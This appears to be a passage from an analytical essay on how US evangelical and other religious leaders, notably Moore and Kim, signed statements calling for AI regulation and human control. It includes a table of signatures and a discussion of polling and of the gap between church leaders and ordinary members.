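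The next day in Rome, Moore and Kim joined other Christian and Jewish leaders in signing a joint statement organized by the American Security Foundation, according to Christian Daily's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders*. *A Christian Vision for the Future of AI* (Kim, 2026) lists the statement's principles as accuracy, transparency, privacy, security and the common good of human dignity. These are about as broad as those of the Vatican's Rome Call. Kim also praised Leo's encyclical and described regulation as "a guardrail, not a brake". In 1982, by contrast, the director of the Washington office of Kim's association warned the White House that the Catholic bishops were drifting left.

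The Institute assembled its widest coalition in New Orleans in January 2026. Nguyen (2026), in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*, describes about 90 people who did not know who else was coming, with church leaders and conservative academics seated beside union representatives. The Institute deliberately invited nobody from the AI industry. Each position in the final text had the approval of at least 94 percent of those present. That figure partly reflects the guest list, because the organizers left out the people most likely to object.

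The result was the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published in March with 33 principles. Its signers repeated the call to prohibit superintelligence and opposed legal personhood for AI, as Leo later did. They also wanted independent overseers to review highly autonomous systems before developers build them, and to have the authority to forbid them. Leo has not clearly called for overseers to have that authority.

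The table shows which of these statements Moore and Kim signed.

| Date | Statement | Main request | Moore | Kim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 May 2025 | Letter to Trump | An advisory council | Yes | No |
| 23 June 2025 | Letter to Congress | Drop the moratorium on state laws | No | Yes |
| 22 October 2025 | Superintelligence statement | Prohibit development until it is safe and has public support | Yes | Yes |
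| 23 October 2025 | Joint statement in Rome | Keep AI ethical and under human control | Yes | Yes |
| 24 November 2025 | Letter to Congress | Keep preemption out of the defense bill | No | Yes |
| March 2026 | Pro-Human AI Declaration | 33 principles, including independent oversight | Yes | Yes |

Kim did not sign the letter that praised Trump, and Moore did not sign the two letters opposing Republican preemption efforts. Perhaps nobody asked them, but the pattern would also fit if each was protecting his standing, Kim with both parties and Moore with the president. They signed together when the request did not target a particular bill or politician. By March 2026 Moore was willing to appear beside Democrats whose supporters would have disliked his letter to Trump.

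Randi Weingarten, president of a teachers' union, told Nguyen that lawmakers would find such an alliance harder to ignore than a union acting alone. But some of the alliance's members had become openly hostile to the administration. In *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition*, Hardin (2026) quotes Michael Toscano, the other leader of Faith Family Technology, accusing the federal government and Silicon Valley of a "transhumanist project" to replace human beings and families. A Republican loyal to Trump would find that accusation harder to accept than anything Moore had written.

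Party loyalty also affected how people saw AI products. Joe Allen of Humans First told Nguyen that people on the right saw Elon Musk's Grok as their model and Anthropic's as "woke". He thought the distinction was meaningless, but a rule that seems to favor one of those companies could still divide voters who would otherwise support it.

### What ordinary evangelicals think

Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* cited Moore's signature on the October statement as further evidence that concern about AI is strong on the religious right. The article discloses that the Institute is a donor to Transformer's publisher. One leader's signature is weak evidence of what millions of people think. In 1983, for example, most evangelicals supported a nuclear freeze while Jerry Falwell campaigned against it.

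The Future of Life Institute has published encouraging polls, but their main results cover the whole country. In October 2025, 64 percent of American adults thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or ever. In *New Poll* (2026), 69 percent of 1,004 likely voters wanted to prohibit superintelligence until it is proven safe. Respondents had to choose between opposing statements, so the wording of the alternative could have affected the results. The Institute also campaigns for a prohibition, so it has an interest in a high number.

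White evangelical voters are largely Republican, so Republican opinion is a rough guide to evangelical opinion. By that measure, most white evangelicals probably want AI regulated and think it is advancing too quickly. But their views may differ from those of other Republicans, and Republicans' worry about the pace of AI seemed to fall in the summer of 2026. Many Black and Hispanic evangelicals also vote differently from white ones.

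Some evangelicals want faster AI development, or at least worry more about moving too slowly than too quickly. Moore is one, though he makes an exception for machines nobody can control. Christians who favor AI can point to medical research and Bible translation. Michael Baggot, a Catholic priest who has also warned about AI companions, considers its use in Bible translation a clear benefit. Peter Thiel goes much further and associates demands for safety with the Antichrist. Andrea Sparks, who runs a campaign against online child exploitation in Texas, told Chow that this argument "blew my mind", because she thinks AI companions draw people away from loving God and one another.

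Evangelical leaders and members may differ most clearly in what they pay attention to. Moore and Kim have signed statements about superintelligence, while the pastors and parents Chow describes mainly worry about children and chatbots. Nina Lutz, a doctoral student, interviewed 40 faith leaders about technology and found many of them troubled by the rush to build AI, but they too were leaders rather than ordinary members. According to a headline in Baptist Message, pastors told Barna, a Christian polling company, that churches need guidelines on AI but few have them. Many churchgoers may therefore have heard nothing official about AI from their own church, even if a national leader has signed several statements on it.
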